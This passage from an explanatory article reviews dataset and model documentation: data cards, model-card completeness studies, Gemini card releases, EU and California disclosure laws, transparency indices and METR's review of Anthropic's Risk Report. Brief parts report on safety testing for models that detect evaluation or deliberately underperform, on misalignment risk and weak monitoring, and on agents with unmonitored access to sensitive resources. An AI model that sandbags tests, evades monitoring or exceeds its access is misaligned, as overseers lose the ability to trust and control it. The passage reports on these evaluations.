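The draft card showed that nearly 40% of the age labels were "unknown". The reviewers could not tell whether that was acceptable, so they asked how annotators decided to use the label. High rates turned out to be fairly normal for this kind of data. The team attributed them to the small size of some bounding boxes, since 30% of the boxes covered less than 1% of the image.

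The team added a section on box sizes, so readers can check the explanation. Among boxes where both age and gender were unknown, 48.5% were that small, compared with 17.2% of boxes where annotators had labelled both. Size clearly matters, but just over half of the boxes with both labels unknown were larger. The card also mentions partly hidden people. A researcher who dropped all the "unknown" boxes would be left with people who appear larger and are easier to see, and might overestimate how well a system works.

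The second case began when a Google team noticed that some models were using names to classify people's gender. Earlier training datasets had too few names that were from outside the United States or uncommon in English. The team built a more geographically diverse test set from Wikipedia biographies, and wrote a card for readers with and without technical knowledge.

Writing the card took about 20 hours. It also made the team reconsider how it had selected the data and what it had assumed, which lengthened the project. Experts who discussed the card with the team pointed out that a biography often doesn't make a person's gender clear. The team decided to label perceived gender, based on gendered words in the text, and to label biographies of groups "neutral". The finished card explains this choice and why the dataset leaves out non-binary people. Some of the comments were about the dataset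 rather than the card and would have been more useful at the design stage.

### The Playbook and its use outside Google

Pushkarna and Zaldivar turned the method into a free toolkit, the Data Cards Playbook, which they launched in November 2022 with 33 activities in four modules. A team chooses its readers and builds a template in Ask, tests the template in Inspect, fills in the card in Answer, and checks the result in Audit. Some activities take less than half an hour and others need several sessions. In one, the team sorts questions into those software can answer and those that need a person. The list on Google Research's *Activities* page has since shrunk to 30.

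One data operations team at Google used its data card from the start. Researchers requested datasets through it, and the team then used it to track the work, collect details from labelling companies and manage approvals. By the time the team handed a dataset over, much of the documentation already existed.

Use outside Google is harder to confirm. Pushkarna and Zaldivar reported that the GEM project, which tests systems that generate text, produced its data cards through Playbook activities. The US Defense Department's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) announced in 2021 that it had adopted data cards, but its *Enabling AI with Data Cards* does not mention Google's framework. In that document, data cards also cover a model's performance and biases, which usually belong in a model card.

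### Evidence that data cards help

The case for data cards rests mostly on what their designers saw inside one company, often while helping to write the cards. Pushkarna and colleagues called the evidence from their case studies "qualitative and anecdotal" and wrote that quantitative measures of the cards' value would have to wait for wider adoption. The case studies give good reason to believe that writing a card can improve a dataset, but much less reason to believe that readers then make better decisions. Some agents told the MIAP team that its card was useful, but nobody compared their choices with those of people who had no card.

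Later studies have mostly measured what dataset documentation contains. Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin checked the web pages of 100 popular datasets in *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025, first appeared in 2023). Very few had more than half of the recommended information. Ninety-five pages described earlier uses of the dataset, and two described unsuitable uses. Of the 38 datasets about people, only two had any information about consent. Some gaps reflected the website's design. Every Kaggle page had summary statistics and no Hugging Face page did, which suggests that a built-in field is more effective than general advice.

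The same kinds of gaps appear in newer studies. In *TEDI* (2025), Hutiri, Cimpoi and colleagues examined the documentation of 114 datasets that include human voices and found that few covered consent, privacy or harmful content. Zhang and colleagues studied 6,481 data cards from Hugging Face and found that technical details were much more complete than information about privacy, legal issues or limitations. The neglected topics largely fall under microscope questions, which Google's producers had found hardest.

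Even a thorough data card can mislead if it describes a dataset only as a whole. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) describes a well-documented dataset of online speech from four countries. For the Kenyan part, agreement on the labels scored 0.13, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. A data card would not show this low agreement unless its writer answered the labelling questions separately for each country.

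*Workflow Cards* (2026) reports an experiment in which a language model answered questions using several documents at once. Removing the data card barely changed the model's score, but removing the workflow card, a record of how a computation ran, cut it from 0.611 to 0.265. The researchers had designed the workflow card themselves, and the result depends heavily on which questions they asked.

*Impact Assessment Card* (2025) describes an experiment with a different kind of card, a short one about an AI system's risks and benefits. In the experiment, 235 people completed a writing task using either the card or a longer report. Those with the card finished faster and wrote better answers. Members of the public rated the card's usability at 63 out of 100 and the report's at 49, a wider gap than among developers or compliance experts, although the public's answers were weaker than the experts'.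 These results give some reason to think that a short card could also help the users whom the data card framework leaves to other documents.

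## How to judge published model documentation, and how the practice has fared

Someone deciding how much to rely on a model's documentation can ask whether it exists and was published in time, whether the difficult parts are filled in, whether outsiders can check it, and whether anyone uses it. There is much better evidence on the first two questions than on the last.

### Is there a card, and did it come in time?

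The largest count comes from Hugging Face, a website where people share trained models. It displays each model's description under the label "Model Card" but does not check what the uploader wrote. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) looked at all 74,970 models on the site in October 2022 and found that 32,111 (42.8%) had a card. Those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The number of models on the site nearly doubled over the next five months, and the percentages may have changed a good deal since.

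Large AI companies usually document their leading models, and the disputes are about how soon they do it. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without a model card. Tulsee Doshi, Zaldivar's co-author on the five-step guide, was by then head of product for Gemini. She told TechCrunch that Google considered the release experimental and would publish a card when the model became generally available. But Google had opened the model to free users within days, and calling the release experimental did not reduce the risks they faced.

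Google published a short card in mid-April, about three weeks after the release, and outside experts complained that it had few details about safety testing. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking a safety reporting commitment it made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments.

Google was quicker to document Gemini 4 Argon. Mills (2026) reported in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* that a small group of cybersecurity partners got the model on September 30, 2026. Google released it generally on October 13, and the same day Dragan and Popa (2026) described the company's approach to safety in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. A long safety report is also dated October 2026.

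Mitchell and colleagues expected companies to publish cards voluntarily. Two laws now require some documentation of the largest models, but differ on who gets to read it.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to document | Companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU, with exemptions for many open-source models | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations |
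| What they document | Design, training process, data sources, computing power, energy use and acceptable uses | Intended uses, restrictions, languages and types of output; the largest companies add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments |
| Who receives it | Regulators on request, and companies that build on the model | The public |
| When the duty began | August 2, 2025 for new models; August 2, 2027 for older ones | January 1, 2026 |

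The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models includes a Model Documentation Form that companies can use to meet the first set of duties. Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties also apply to companies that do not sign. The form specifies whether each item is for regulators, companies building on the model, or both. The code encourages companies to consider publishing the information but does not require them to do so. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission has been able to fine companies for breaches since August 2026.

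SB 53 requires companies to publish the information by the time a model is released, and they can do so in a model card or system card. This addresses late cards, at least for models above the threshold. The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. That definition does not cover problems such as a smile detector working badly for older men.

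Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that voluntary commitments and recent legislation increasingly favour non-public disclosure. The EU form is an example. It has the advantage that a regulator can demand details a company would never publish, but a journalist or a person harmed by the model cannot see them.

### Are the hard parts filled in?

Liang and colleagues also searched the Hugging Face cards for keywords to see which sections they contained. The table compares all the cards with those of the 100 most downloaded models.

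| Section | All cards | Top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers mostly described how they had built the model and left out how well it worked. Popular models had better cards, but fewer than half of even those had an evaluation section. Software had apparently generated about 85% of the environmental sections. It can record the energy used in a training run, but not the developers' concerns.

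Sections that were present could also omit important information. Among cards with a section on uses, only 8.1% discussed improper or out-of-scope uses. Evaluation sections tended to give one score for a whole test set, without the disaggregated results that were the main point of the 2019 proposal.

Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023), in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, graded model cards by hand with a scoring guide based on the original nine sections. Their sample included 50 Hugging Face models with more than 5,000 downloads a month, as well as models from GitHub and from companies. Most teams that used the name "model card" had not provided meaningful and comprehensive documentation. The weakest areas included how the data was collected, what the evaluation statistics meant, and concrete steps on ethics.

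The researchers then built DocML to test whether prompting people at the right moment would help. DocML is a notebook add-on that lets data scientists write and update a card while developing the model, and it prompts them to complete the sections they tend to skip, especially those on ethics. In a lab study with 16 participants, people who had the tool adopted better documentation practices and thought more carefully about ethical concerns and the setting in which the model would be used. This supports the data cards project's advice not to leave documentation until last. But the study was small, and a lab session lacks the deadlines that lead teams to skip these sections.

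Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) provides the most systematic evidence on disclosure by the companies behind the best-known models. It scores companies on 100 indicators of whether they disclose useful information about their general-purpose models and their practices. In December 2025 the average score across 13 companies was 41 out of 100, down 17 points from 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

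The drop overstates how much companies changed. The researchers had made several indicators harder to satisfy and added four companies that all scored poorly. Without those four, the average would be about 50. Still, Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37. Only 30% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report on themselves, down from 74% a year earlier.

In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) gave Google, OpenAI and four other companies zero for basic information about the model, which includes its size and architecture. Many 2019 cards would have given these under Model Details. Google's score was for Gemini 2.5 and was settled before the company released its next generation of models.

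Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) was meant to be fuller than its predecessors, with more about the training data and intended uses. Google has kept publishing cards for later models, some of which refer back to earlier cards. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), for instance, lists the model as based on Gemini 3.5 Flash, so a reader who wants to trace its origins also has to find the older card.

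Google treats its model cards as summaries and puts more detail in separate technical reports, according to its *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025). Other companies put much of that detail in a system card, a report on a deployed AI system that usually includes safety tests. The documents have grown far beyond the one to two pages that Mitchell and colleagues recommended. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has more than 90 pages.

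The Argon report is organized around threats: help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control over the model. Each of the chapters on misuse covers testing by outsiders. The chapter on weapons also covers whether the model detected that it was being tested or deliberately did badly. The 2019 format has no place for this question, which didn't arise for models such as smile detectors.

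Overall scores on bias tests have mostly replaced group-by-group results. The 2025 system cards for OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude 4 report results on a test called BBQ. In one BBQ question, a grandfather and grandson are trying to book a ride, and the model is asked which of them was uncomfortable using the phone. The story doesn't give the answer, so a model that picks the grandfather is relying on a stereotype.

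BBQ measures how a model talks about older people. That is worth testing, but a disaggregated evaluation would measure how well the model works for them. A model could score perfectly on BBQ and still give worse medical advice to people who write in a regional dialect. Disaggregated evaluation is difficult partly because a general-purpose model has no single task on which to compare error rates, but developers could still choose a few common tasks and report results by language, dialect or country.

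Neither law requires companies to publish error rates for particular groups. The EU form covers how a company looked for bias in its training data, and SB 53 covers catastrophic risk.

### Can anyone check it?

Anyone with the skill and computing power can download an open model from Hugging Face and rerun the tests on its card, provided the test data is public. Outsiders can usually send questions to a closed commercial model and study the answers, but they need the company's cooperation to check claims about how it trained the model or monitors it.

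Anthropic has allowed some outside review. Its *Risk Report*, published in August 2026 with parts blacked out, argues that the company's models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, read the internal version of the section on misalignment, which means that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

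A member of the public could not have discovered this by reading more carefully, because Anthropic had withheld the relevant examples. It may have had good reasons, since details of how monitoring fails could help someone evade it.

Jurkovic and colleagues based their review entirely on Anthropic's internal report, so they could judge whether its evidence supported its conclusions but could not repeat the tests. Anthropic also had the right to redact the review or stop its publication, so an unfavourable review might never have appeared. The company made no redactions, and the reviewers changed some wording but none of their conclusions after hearing from it.

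METR had much more access for its next assessment, which covered the risk that AI would speed up AI research. Anthropic shared a private version of its Risk Report and extensive unpublished data. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed a threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

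The two versions of Anthropic's report also differed in how certain they sounded. The public version described the speed-up from AI as "not yet by a factor of 2", according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, and the company thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public wording was consistent with that figure but gave readers little idea how close it was to two.

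Outside review can also improve a document. In May, METR (2026) found that a section of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, and expected the company to publish a revised version. Companies also have reason to be careful under SB 53, which bars them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. California's attorney general can act on a false claim only after someone discovers it.

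Disclosing more gives critics more material, so an open company can look worse than one that kept quiet about similar problems. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi credited Anthropic with revealing a great deal that it did not have to. The disclosures included a case in which AI agents had access to sensitive resources without monitoring or restrictions.

### Does anyone use it?

The most direct test of whether cards affect behaviour comes from the Hugging Face study, in which Liang and colleagues chose 42 popular models that had no card or one of at most 100 words. One of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote a detailed card for each model, spending about 40 minutes per card on average. They then compared the models' downloads in the three weeks before and after the cards were added with those of 92 similar models whose cards they left alone.

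They added the cards in two batches, a week apart. Downloads of the 16 models in the second batch rose by 29%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 11% to 48%, while the comparison models showed no significant change. For the 26 models in the first batch, downloads rose by 2.2%, about the same as the 2.4% rise in the comparison group.

The researchers suggested that Thanksgiving might have hidden an effect in the first batch. This explanation is not very convincing, because the three weeks after the second batch also included the holiday, and a general lull should have affected the comparison models too. With so few models, a surge of interest in two or three of them could produce a difference like this, so the experiment gives only weak evidence that cards increase downloads.

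Downloads are also a poor measure of what Mitchell and colleagues wanted. A good card should sometimes put people off, for example when a hospital learns from it that nobody has tested the model on children. A better experiment would have people choose between several models, some unsuitable for the task, and test whether people given cards chose better.

Such experiments are rare. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. Only two were controlled experiments, while 106 used interviews. Companies had increasingly adopted documentation, guidelines and software toolkits, but these were often poorly suited to the particular product or stage of work. Because the review covered only studies involving people in industry, it offers little evidence on whether customers or the public read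 the results.

A model card may be least useful to the people most affected by the model. If a bank's model refuses someone a loan, the applicant may not know which model the bank used, and the card would give error rates for a group, not the reason for this refusal. The applicant would need an explanation of the decision and a way to appeal it. A card could still help a lawyer or campaign group show that the model makes more mistakes on people like the applicant, but only if the developer had measured and published those results. Developers have an obvious reason not to, since the results could make their own product look bad.

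The best current argument for cards is that they help the people who write and audit them. DocML's users thought harder about ethics, and one Google team changed how it labelled gender while writing a data card. METR's reviewers could challenge Anthropic's reasoning because the company had written it down. Cards can bring these benefits even if few people read them, as long as their writers take them seriously.

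Some of the people who developed these documents want governments to require them. In *The CLeAR Documentation Framework for AI Transparency* (2024), Kasia Chmielinski and colleagues, including Margaret Mitchell, argued that documentation should be mandatory whenever anyone creates, uses or sells a dataset, model or AI system. CLeAR stands for comparable, legible, actionable and robust. Documentation is "robust" if organizations keep it up to date and provide the resources to do so.

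Their proposal is much broader than either the EU or the California law, since it would also cover a small company's hiring model or a dataset of faces. It would address missing cards and make it harder for companies with bad results to stay silent. For the published answers to be useful, regulators would also have to specify the difficult parts, such as which groups a hiring model must be tested on, and have the staff to check the results.
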